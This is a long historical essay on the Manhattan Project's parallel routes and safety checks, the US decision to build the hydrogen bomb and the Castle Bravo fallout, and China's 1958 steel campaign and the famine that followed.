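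The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, about $390 million. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using nearly 1 percent of the electricity generated in the United States. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate that 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. These figures are better evidence that the project was an all-in commitment than its share of GDP is.

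None of the three methods of enriching uranium worked well enough alone, so engineers linked them. The thermal plant raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.7 to 0.86 percent, but this gave the other plants a better starting material. Together, the three methods produced enough enriched uranium for one bomb by August 1945.

Plutonium turned out to be a much more productive route than enriched uranium. Each of Hanford's three reactors ran at 250 megawatts and made about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, for a total of about 560 grams a day. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.3 kilograms, so Hanford could supply a new bomb about every eleven days. Oak Ridge made enough enriched uranium for three or four bombs in all of 1945. With hindsight, Conant could have saved most of the money by choosing plutonium alone, but he had particular doubts about plutonium in 1942, and the plutonium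 route nearly failed two years later.

### The plutonium crisis of 1944

The simplest bomb works like a gun. It fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, and together they are large enough for a chain reaction. If a stray neutron starts the reaction before the pieces have fully joined, the bomb blows itself apart with little force.

In April 1944 the first sample of reactor-made plutonium arrived at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico. It came from a trial reactor at Oak Ridge (Morgan, 2021, *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*). Emilio Segrè's group found that its atoms were splitting spontaneously, and so releasing neutrons, about five times as fast as the laboratory had expected (*Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, 2021). The cause was plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium in a reactor absorbs an extra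 neutron. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this. On 17 July the project's leaders abandoned the gun-type plutonium bomb.

That month, 45,000 people were living in the construction camp at Hanford. The government was building a plutonium factory there before it had enough plutonium to know whether the metal would work in a bomb.

Los Alamos had one other idea, an implosion bomb, in which explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. Squeezing the plutonium is much faster than using a gun to join two pieces. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea with little support, because the gun seemed so practical. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that a faster, more even squeeze would solve several problems. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, then brought in an explosives expert, George Kistiakowsky.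 When the gun failed, the laboratory already had a small implosion team to build on.

Implosion was a long way from a working design. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (Brown and Borovina, 2021) lists what the laboratory still did not know that spring, including how to turn many outward explosions into one inward one and how to set them all off at the same moment. According to the Department of Energy's online history of the project, an implosion weapon "looked like a long shot" that summer.

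On 20 July Oppenheimer ordered that implosion should have "all possible priority", but also that nothing essential to the uranium gun should be left undone. By 14 August he had set up two new divisions, one for the bomb's physics and one for its explosives. Hundreds of experiments followed. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes how confidence was at one point so low that the project ordered a 214-ton steel vessel to catch the plutonium if the test failed. The project did not use the vessel, and the test, codenamed Trinity, succeeded on 16 July 1945.

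The uranium gun was so reliable that Los Alamos never tested a complete one before Hiroshima. Carr argues that the project still took so much trouble over plutonium because uranium-235 was too scarce. A single bomb with no second one for months would have had little military value, and Conant had assumed a dozen or more in his original case.

The project therefore hedged twice, with several sources of fissile material and two ways of setting it off. The second hedge cost very little, since for most of its first year it was little more than Neddermeyer's neglected experiments. But every hedge served the same goal. All the routes would have failed if a bomb had needed tons of material instead of kilograms, and none would have helped if the country had turned out not to need the bomb.

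### When a goal is "a Manhattan Project away"

Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a paper about AGI, that whether enough money can buy a technology depends on how easily people can divide the problem into parts and work on them at the same time, which they call its surface area. People who call for a new Manhattan Project usually assume that enough money can buy any technology. But in 1932, Levin and Maas argue, the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Physicists had not yet discovered fission, so they could not have known what to spend the money on.

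Six signs suggest that a goal has come within reach. Researchers can list the remaining sub-problems and estimate how much progress a given amount of money will buy. Much of the work needs equipment more than new ideas. Several approaches are available, tests give quick results, and well-informed people start acting as if success were near.

The uranium bomb of 1942 met the first four signs fairly well. Its basic physics was settled, and the main jobs left were to separate the isotope, shape the metal and build the gun. More separation equipment would produce more uranium-235. The project was weaker on testing, because engineers could practise with ordinary explosives and substitute metals but had almost no bomb material until 1944. The last sign would have misled anyone watching Germany, where Heisenberg reached the opposite judgement.

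Plutonium met the conditions less well. When Roosevelt approved the programme, no one had run a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team first did in Chicago in December 1942. No one knew about the plutonium-240 problem or how to make an implosion work, either. The first reactor at Hanford unexpectedly shut down soon after starting, because fission was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. Engineers restarted it by loading extra fuel, which was possible only because DuPont, the contractor, had insisted on about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for.

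Not all of the science had to be finished, because the project had one route that needed mostly engineering, and this made it reasonable to gamble on another where the science was still uncertain. The uncertainty did delay the project. In May 1942 the programme heads predicted six bombs by July 1944, but the first was not ready until July 1945. The physicist Arthur Compton's 1941 *Report of the Uranium Committee* had been closer, giving three to five years as an optimistic estimate for separating enough uranium.

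Levin and Maas also warn that once a government believes a goal is within reach, it will suspect that its rivals do too and start racing them at once. Conant reasoned this way in 1942.

### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

The project's scientists did check one way the bomb could work too well. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion then heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan that summer to discuss it with Compton.

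Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. The fullest written answer is report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains its method. Nitrogen fusion heats the air, but the hot air also loses energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the air loses it. The report defines the safety factor as the ratio of energy loss to energy production, so any value above 1 is safe.

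Where they were unsure, the three men assumed the worst case, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value, about 1.6, came at around a hundred billion degrees, but an atomic bomb heats the air to only a few million. By the report's figures, heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms.

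That is a wide margin, but nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. LA-602 is dated August 1946, a year after the test, though the scientists had made similar calculations beforehand. It concludes that some more complicated form of burning remained a "distant possibility" and that further work was "highly desirable". Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to make the measurements, which showed that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed.

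According to a popular story, Compton was willing to go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces this story to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Bethe said there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". He was right about the physics, but the calculation could have contained a mistake, and those who checked it were colleagues on the same secret project. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prize-winning physicist, raised a similar worry about underwater bomb tests. He did not really expect a disaster, but he thought that outsiders would find the case for taking even a slight risk "exceedingly weak", and that the public might turn against science if it learned how thin the evidence was.

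The check also covered only the physical effects of the explosion. The larger danger was what governments would do once they had the bomb, and the project had no comparable procedure for examining that.

### The original reason disappears

The army did not create Alsos, its unit for investigating German nuclear work, until late 1943. In November 1944 the unit captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg, and its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Later searches confirmed this. In April 1945 the Americans reached Heisenberg's laboratory in Haigerloch and found a small test reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

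By then the project's leaders had already stopped relying on the German threat to justify the work. On 7 August 1944, three months before the Strasbourg discovery, Groves gave General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, a new timetable, under which a uranium bomb would be ready by 1 August 1945. The two agreed that Germany might well surrender before that date and that any bomb would probably be used against Japan.

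Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. He resigned in late 1944, when he learned that there would not be one, and is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Forty years later he recalled the reasons colleagues had given him for staying. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

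The government hardly considered whether to continue. If it had, it might well have decided to finish the bomb, since the war with Japan was still killing large numbers of people and most of the money was spent. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war economy, warned Roosevelt that the cost was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a result, and proposed an outside review. Byrnes was worried about waste and political blame, not about whether the bomb still had a purpose. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, dismissed the proposal.

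Work on the bomb sped up as its original purpose, protecting the Allies from Germany, faded. Builders at the Trinity site worked 30 days in a row, took a short break and then did the same again. Germany surrendered in May, and the test took place just before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. According to Carr, American leaders wanted Truman to know before the negotiations whether the country had a working bomb. By then, the bomb had become a way to defeat Japan and a source of strength in dealing with the Soviet Union.

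The strongest internal objection came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven scientists under the physicist James Franck sent the government the Franck Report. It argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because other countries' scientists knew the basic physics and could repeat the work. It also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. The report proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

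A committee advising Truman had already recommended using the bomb on Japan. Its panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, replied to the Franck report on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They had practical reasons for doubt, since a demonstration might fail and would use up one of very few bombs. But the panel had been asked only how to end the war, and its reply did not address the Franck committee's main concern, which was what would happen afterward.

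### The four-year monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after Trinity. Bush and Conant had told Stimson in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves had expected the lead to last up to 20 years. In July 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

Spies at Los Alamos helped the Soviet scientists, whose first bomb closely followed the Nagasaki design. The scientists also learned a great deal from public information. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and days later the US government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, which described the methods the project had tried. A country building a bomb later could avoid much of the uncertainty that had led Conant to pay for four routes.

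While it lasted, the monopoly looked like a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. Some people wanted to use it to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, an online essay, retells von Neumann's version of the idea as a fable about how the United States should have ordered the Soviet Union to accept inspections or be destroyed. The essay presents the failure to do so as a lesson in political inertia, since the government did not act despite years of warning from experts.

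Readers of the essay reasonably objected that inspectors would have had to watch every country that might build a bomb, including allies, for as long as the weapon remained dangerous. They also objected that Stalin, with a large army already close to America's allies in Europe, might have treated the threat as a bluff. The author replied that inspectors could concentrate on a few bottlenecks, such as uranium ore and the huge amounts of electricity needed for enrichment. That would have made inspection easier but would not have persuaded Stalin to accept it.

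The threat would also have been hard to carry out. In mid-1946 the United States had only about nine bombs, too few to be sure of defeating a country the size of the Soviet Union. That June it proposed instead that an international authority control atomic energy everywhere, from the uranium mines onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and by the end of 1946 the talks were deadlocked.

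## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1954

In October 1949 the US government's senior nuclear advisers recommended against building a hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined effort would probably succeed, and they worried about the result because nothing would limit the size of the explosion. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, although nobody yet knew how to make such a bomb.

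An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, whereas a hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones. The main fuel was to be deuterium, a form of hydrogen that is cheap to extract from water. Deuterium fuses only at hundreds of millions of degrees, so an atomic bomb would have to ignite it. Edward Teller and a few colleagues had worked on this idea, known as the Super, since 1942, but it had never been a high priority.

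After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, most proposals for an American response involved more uranium and more atomic bombs. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called instead for a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, with as much money and talent as the first atomic bomb had taken, if necessary. Edward Teller and two other well-known physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, also lobbied for it. The Commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, a group of wartime scientific leaders under Robert Oppenheimer that included James Conant and Enrico Fermi.

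### The advisers' report

The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October with eight of its nine members present. It judged that an "imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Critics later accused the committee of understating the technical prospects because of its moral objections. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, replies in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the forecast could hardly have been more positive at the time. The forecast was also about right, since the first full test came three years later.

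The committee saw a serious problem with testing. Calculations could help, but only exploding a real device would show whether a design worked, and it might take many explosions to show that no design would work. The project therefore had no obvious point at which to stop between cheap work on paper and building the weapon.

If the deuterium could be ignited, adding more of it would make the explosion bigger. The committee expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, with a damage area of hundreds of square miles. That estimate was for a bomb delivered by aircraft, and one carried by ship could be as large as its builders wanted.

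All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted it to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that its dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage. If the Soviet Union built and used one, they argued, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. They also hoped American restraint would set an example.

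Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they made the more practical proposal that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. No inspectors would be needed, because a country could not be confident of its bomb without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test.

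All of these men wanted the country to stay armed, but to put its effort into the atomic bomb, which it already understood. The same report called for more fissionable material, atomic weapons suited to the battlefield, and work on the "booster", an atomic bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to make the fission more efficient.

That December, Lee DuBridge, a committee member and president of Caltech, compared the military value of the Super with that of the atomic bombs that could be made in its place (Galison and Bernstein, 1989, *In Any Light*). The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. For any realistic target, DuBridge thought, 30 atomic bombs would do as well as one Super. Each Super would need the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium, a rarer form of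 hydrogen that ignites more easily than deuterium, would take up reactor time that could have produced four more. A Super would therefore do the work of 30 atomic bombs while using the resources for eight. After allowing for development, he put its advantage at only two or three to one.

### The case for going ahead

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, went through the General Advisory Committee's arguments one by one in a letter to Truman. He thought they contradicted each other. If the Super would do little that atomic bombs could not, there was no reason to single it out, but if it was a new order of destruction, atomic bombs could not be an adequate reply. By his figures, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He added that an attacker with a few Supers could use them on cities and save hundreds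 of atomic bombs for the enemy's airfields, which would weaken any retaliation.

McMahon saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones, and pointed to the fire raids on Hamburg and Tokyo. This was a fair reply to anyone who accepted those raids, but less of an answer to DuBridge, who said that if America's moral position was already bad, that was a reason to improve it.

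Strauss (1949) argued in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds, and that the United States should never be less well armed than a possible enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) said that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it.

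Both sides accepted that the weapon would be especially dangerous to the United States, which had more big coastal cities that a ship could attack. They disagreed about whether anything the United States did would affect Soviet decisions. The committee's majority had little to say on this point. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, after listening to Oppenheimer, asked a colleague, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?"

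### A seven-minute meeting

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the Super. Its chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman a memorandum, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, which shows that even the two members in favour, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to talk to the Soviet government first. They proposed a secret approach about controlling all weapons of mass destruction, and wanted to build the bomb if that failed. The memorandum also described the proposal by Fermi and Rabi, two of the bomb's strongest opponents, in a single sentence. They too wanted to talk to Moscow first, though about something different, but nobody worked the two pairs' ideas into a plan.

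Truman gave the question to Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense. Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other, and the three met only twice. Secrecy kept most other people out of the debate. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in *The New York Review of Books* (1982) that George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never learned how many atomic bombs the United States had.

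On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended that Truman go ahead, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. By one account Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said, "we have no choice." Acheson's draft had included an exit point, a paragraph that put off any decision on producing the bomb until scientists knew whether it would work, but he removed it at Johnson's insistence.

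Truman told the public only that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons. In a poll taken that week, 73 percent approved of developing the hydrogen bomb and 18 percent did not, but opinion was almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68 percent wanted to seek one first. But Truman had learned the day after his announcement that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy. On 10 March he secretly ordered preparations for mass production, without waiting to find out whether the bomb was possible.

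The Joint Chiefs expected to spend $100 million to $200 million on developing and testing one bomb, less than a tenth of what the Manhattan Project had cost. Reactor time and theoretical physicists were much scarcer than money, and the Super took both from the atomic bomb programme.

### Committing before a route existed

The 1950 design did not work. Teller planned to heat one end of a mass of liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb and let the fusion spread. But hot deuterium loses energy as radiation, and the reaction tends to go out. Adding tritium would help, but reactors could make it only slowly and at great expense.

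During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and Fermi, who was helping despite his opposition, found that the burning would probably die away. Estimates of the tritium needed kept rising. In August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible or made economic sense. In November Dean, by then the Commission's chairman, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 atomic bombs. That trade would have weakened the country, since DuBridge reckoned that 30 atomic bombs could do the same job.

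Early in 1951 Ulam took Teller a new idea, and Teller developed it. The atomic bomb's X-rays would compress the fuel instead of just heating it. In dense fuel the nuclei collide much more often, so the fuel can burn before it cools or flies apart. Their joint report is dated 9 March. By early April Teller had a paper design for a new type of bomb, which removed the need for huge amounts of tritium.

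The idea changed several minds. Teller recalled that Oppenheimer warmly supported it at a meeting in Princeton that June. Oppenheimer later explained that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only once it works. Hans Bethe had called the project morally wrong in February 1950, but he agreed to consult on it after the Korean War broke out, still hoping it would prove impossible. He had always said he would help if the Soviet Union might get the bomb first, and he joined fully once a bomb was clearly possible.

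Galison and Bernstein show that hardly any of the scientists held one position throughout. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. These changes make the 1949 objections look weaker than they were. A moral objection is easier to maintain when the weapon probably won't work, but the Teller–Ulam design did not resolve the committee's main worry, which was that the bomb would be too powerful.

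York says that Teller and Ulam found a workable design during the final calculations for George, a fusion experiment that the government had added in response to the Soviet test. Truman's order helped in that sense, because it funded the experiment and brought people to the problem. His March order is harder to defend. It prepared factories for a design that failed, and the waste was limited partly because the new reactors could also make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. The Super of 1950 did badly on the signs that Levin and Maas suggest for judging whether a goal is within reach. It had one main approach and no quick tests, and it needed an idea more than equipment. Research and small experiments were a reasonable bet at that stage, and the advisory committee had already backed some of them in the booster programme.

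In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, after hearings in which one of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported that he admitted the majority statement he signed had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. The chairman of the hearing board held that advisers on these matters should be convinced of the need for the strongest possible offensive forces, a rule under which a government will hear little advice to stop.

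### Castle Bravo

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device, codenamed Mike, on 1 November 1952. It released as much energy as ten million tons of TNT, or ten megatons, roughly a thousand times the energy of the first atomic bombs. Mike was not a practical weapon because its liquid deuterium fuel had to be kept extremely cold. The United States first tested a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. That test, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons, when its designers had expected about 6.

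The designers' mistake was to treat lithium-7 as almost inert. It made up about 60 percent of the lithium in the bomb. The rest was lithium-6, which turns into tritium and helium when a neutron hits it. But a fast neutron also breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, a reaction that had not shown up in earlier measurements. The extra tritium fueled more fusion, which released more fast neutrons, and these split more of the uranium around the fuel. Fission of this uranium provided about two-thirds of the bomb's energy and most of its radioactive debris.

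Bravo's designers assumed that an uncertain reaction would not matter, whereas the earlier study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had assumed the worst. Their mistake could not end the world, but it endangered the people living downwind of Bikini.

Weather briefings overnight had shown the winds becoming less favourable, but the commanders went ahead. Hours after the explosion, a white ash of powdered coral fell on Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles to the east, where 64 people were living. Another 18 of its people were on a neighbouring atoll. Children played in the ash. By the time the US Navy evacuated everyone, about two days later, many were vomiting or had burns, and many of the children later developed thyroid tumours. The islanders returned in 1957, after American officials had declared Rongelap safe, and left again in 1985 because they no longer believed it was safe.

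A Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was about 80 miles from Bikini, outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 crew members had radiation sickness when they reached port two weeks later, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Strauss, who by then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that the boat must have been inside the zone. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

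The 1954 tests spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles, according to Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). Both sides had discussed contamination in 1949. The advisory committee warned that it would be "very grave" and that putting uranium around the fuel could make it worse, as the uranium in the Bravo bomb did. McMahon dismissed this as a makeweight argument, having heard that the effects would be no worse than those of ordinary atomic bombs. Strauss told Truman that it would take many hundreds of Supers, not ten, to pollute the earth's atmosphere. His answer did not address what a single bomb could do to people 100 miles away.

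### From 170 bombs to tens of thousands

The Soviet Union tested its first weapon with a fusion component on 12 August 1953. It was tens of times as powerful as a standard atomic bomb, but most of its energy came from fission, and the design could be scaled up only so far. In November 1955 Soviet scientists exploded a true hydrogen bomb of between one and two megatons, based on an idea much like Teller and Ulam's. The American lead in these weapons had lasted three years, a year less than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

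American planners had not foreseen how large nuclear arsenals would become. A defence memorandum in the State Department's files, written after the breakthrough of 1951, described about 100 deliverable hydrogen bombs as a force "of the greatest possible significance". The United States had some 170 atomic bombs in 1949, with a total yield of around 4 megatons. Its stockpile's yield peaked at about 20,500 megatons in 1960, and its number of warheads peaked at about 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet stockpile peaked at about 40,000 warheads in 1986. Estimates of the world total that year range from 65,000 to 70,000, and about 12,000 warheads remain worldwide today.

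The hydrogen bomb program succeeded too well, though it explains the rise in the arsenal's explosive power better than the rise in the number of warheads. The advisory committee had itself asked for more fissionable material and more atomic bombs, and the larger production that followed would have supplied a great many warheads even without the hydrogen bomb.

### Could restraint have worked?

York tested the committee's advice by imagining that the United States had followed it and the Soviet Union had not. In the case he thought most likely, Soviet scientists, without the example of Mike, would have needed until 1957 or 1958 to build a true hydrogen bomb. In the worst plausible case, they would have had it in November 1955, as they actually did. The Soviet test of 1953 would already have alarmed Washington, and an American crash programme, with better computers and several years of booster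 research, would have produced a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In the meantime, the United States would have had its large stock of atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton one that it tested in November 1952. Bethe had first suggested that bomb as a substitute for the Super.

Bundy found this technically convincing but thought it ignored politics. If a president had renounced the weapon and the Soviet Union had then built it, the political damage at home would have been enormous. Bundy thought Truman made the right decision given the choice he faced. The mistake was to offer him only two options. The United States could have proposed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, close to what Fermi and Rabi had suggested. Under such a ban, both countries could have continued their theoretical work, and neither would have had to admit inspectors.

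Vannevar Bush saw in early 1952 that the ban had to come before the first test, Mike. He took the idea to Acheson, who would not try to stop a programme with so much technical and political momentum. Nobody asked Truman to delay Mike for the sake of a ban.

Mike may also have helped the Soviet programme. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued that fallout from the test may have shown Soviet scientists that the fuel had burned under strong compression. Soviet physicists later denied learning anything from the fallout. Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of their hydrogen bombs, recalled that he and a colleague had collected fresh snow to look for traces of the test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

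Soviet records and memoirs that appeared after York and Bundy wrote provide stronger evidence against the idea of leading by example. Soviet work on fusion weapons began in the 1940s, and Sakharov had proposed the main design of the 1953 bomb by the end of 1948, more than a year before Truman's decision. Sakharov believed that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and pressed on either way. The historian David Holloway, who used Soviet archives and interviews for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), also doubts that Stalin would have reciprocated.

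This evidence counts less against a test ban, which did not depend on Stalin's goodwill. He might have refused it, or signed it and then broken it with the 1953 bomb. York thought the chance of a lasting agreement was well below 50 percent, though it would have improved if the matter had stayed open until Stalin had died and Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. By his figures, trying would have delayed the American hydrogen bomb by only a few years, during which atomic bombs would have protected the country. A president who had offered a ban and seen Moscow reject or break it could also have defended that delay to voters far more easily than one who had simply given up the weapon.

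## China's steel campaign in the Great Leap Forward, 1958 to 1960

In 1958 China's leaders set out to overtake Britain as an industrial power, with steel output as the measure. Unlike the builders of the two American bombs, they didn't need to discover anything, because steelmaking was an old technology and China already had modern steelworks. But the campaign helped cause a famine that killed between 15 and 45 million people, by most estimates.

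The steel campaign was part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to turn a poor farming country into an industrial one within a few years. It came much closer to staking everything than the Manhattan Project had. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) reports that China raised the share of national income it invested from 24.9 percent in 1957 to 43.8 percent in 1959. Most of the money went into heavy industry. About 80 percent of the population worked in agriculture and had little to spare, which meant that much of this investment had to come out of their food.

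### A target of twice the previous year's output

China made about 5.35 million tonnes of steel in 1957, and Britain about 20 million. In Moscow that November, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed to overtake the United States in industrial output within 15 years, and Mao declared that China would overtake Britain in the same time. Chinese leaders privately aimed to overtake the United States, according to ChinaFile's *Mao Wished He Could Upend the World Order. Does Xi?* The public goal was not absurd, since Chinese output would have had to grow by about 9 percent a year if British output had stood still.

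In February 1958 the party set a steel target of 6.2 million tonnes for that year, about a sixth more than in 1957. Provincial leaders then began competing to set higher targets, and some promised to reach their 1967 targets within the year. In June Mao told military leaders that China could make 60 million tonnes a year within five years and would "certainly overtake the United States" within ten (*Address by Mao Zedong to the Enlarged Meeting of the Central Military Commission*, 1958). In late August, with four months of the year left, the leadership met at Beidaihe and raised the 1958 target to 10.7 million tonnes, twice the previous year's output.

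China's leaders set the deadline in speeches, with no emergency that required it. In 1957 the country already made 86 percent of the steel products it used, according to Premier Zhou Enlai's *Report on the work of the Government* (1959). But few people with technical knowledge were in a position to object. The historian Donald Wagner explains in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* that the party had turned on its critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, and that it demoted or dismissed engineers and economists who warned about its plans.

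### The backyard furnaces

Wagner thinks small ironworks suited China's conditions at first. Large steelworks needed railways to supply them, but China needed steel to build railways. In June 1957 an engineering conference recommended small blast furnaces of modern design, in plants that would serve local needs. Some poor and isolated regions also had traditional furnaces and people who still knew how to run them.

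The number of small steelworks then grew much faster than the skills needed to run them. In April 1958 the government planned 13,000. It reported 50,000 by the end of July, 240,000 in August and 350,000 by mid-September. That month Mao visited a small traditional works in Anhui province that looked easy for anyone to build, and on 29 September he urged the whole population to make iron. Peasants built furnaces of mud and brick, burned wood and coal in them, and melted down scrap, including their own cooking pots.

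A traditional furnace was hard to run because the operator had to judge it by sound, smell and colour. Learning to do this took a long apprenticeship, and most villages had nobody who had served one. In August 1959 Zhou put the previous year's output of pig iron, the raw material for steel, at 13.69 million tonnes, of which modern plants had made 9.5 million. He left out another 4 to 5 million tonnes that was good only for simple farm tools. By these figures about half of what the small furnaces produced was unfit for making steel.

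The government announced that it had met the steel target for 1958, but more than 3 million of the 10.7 million tonnes were unusable. The usable steel still exceeded the February target, and most of the iron used to make it probably came from modern plants. A survey of 104 small ironworks found that a tonne of pig iron cost 250 yuan on average to produce, about five months' pay for an industrial worker, and 852 yuan at the most expensive works. The survey covered established works and excluded the peasants' furnaces.

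The mass campaign lasted only a couple of months, and Wagner argues that historians blame the furnaces for too much. The larger and longer-lasting movement of people was into cities and construction. In 1958 the government recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities, about twice the size of the 1957 industrial workforce, according to An and colleagues. The previous winter it had mobilised more than 100 million peasants, largely for irrigation and land reclamation. The number of farm workers fell by 38 million between 1957 and 1958. But the furnace campaign was especially damaging because it took people away during the autumn harvest.

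### From false figures to famine

Crops grew well in the good weather of 1958, but in places they rotted in the fields because too few people were left to gather them. A former commune official in Henan province remembered 1958 as "a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest". The government had just created the communes by merging village cooperatives into units of several thousand households. The communes also ran free kitchens that wasted a good deal of food.

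Local officials competed to report success. The party's newspaper praised yields that had supposedly risen by several thousand percent, and an official who reported an ordinary harvest risked looking like an enemy of the campaign. According to *The Great Famine*, an online history, the claims were hard to check because the upheaval had wrecked the government's statistical service. In December 1958 the party announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, nearly double the year before. It cut the figure to 250 million in August 1959 and to 200 million in 1979, barely more than the 1957 harvest of 195 million.

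The leadership acted on the false figures. It believed the country had more grain than it could store, so it told communes to plant other crops, and the area sown with grain fell by 13 percent between 1957 and 1959. The state also raised its compulsory grain purchases from 46 million tonnes in 1957 to 64 million in 1959, while the harvest fell by 15 percent in 1959 alone. Net grain exports nearly doubled from their mid-1950s average, to about 4 million tonnes. The grain left in the countryside dropped from 273 kilograms per person to 193.

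In Guangshan county, in Henan, officials reported a grain harvest of 239,280 tonnes when the true figure was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tonnes, which was under a third of the reported harvest but 85 percent of the real one. When peasants could not deliver it, officials concluded that they were hiding grain and used violence to find it. A third of the county's people died, according to Lu Baoguo, a reporter for the state news agency who travelled through the area in late 1959. He did not write about the bodies he saw in the ditches because he had seen people punished for telling the truth.

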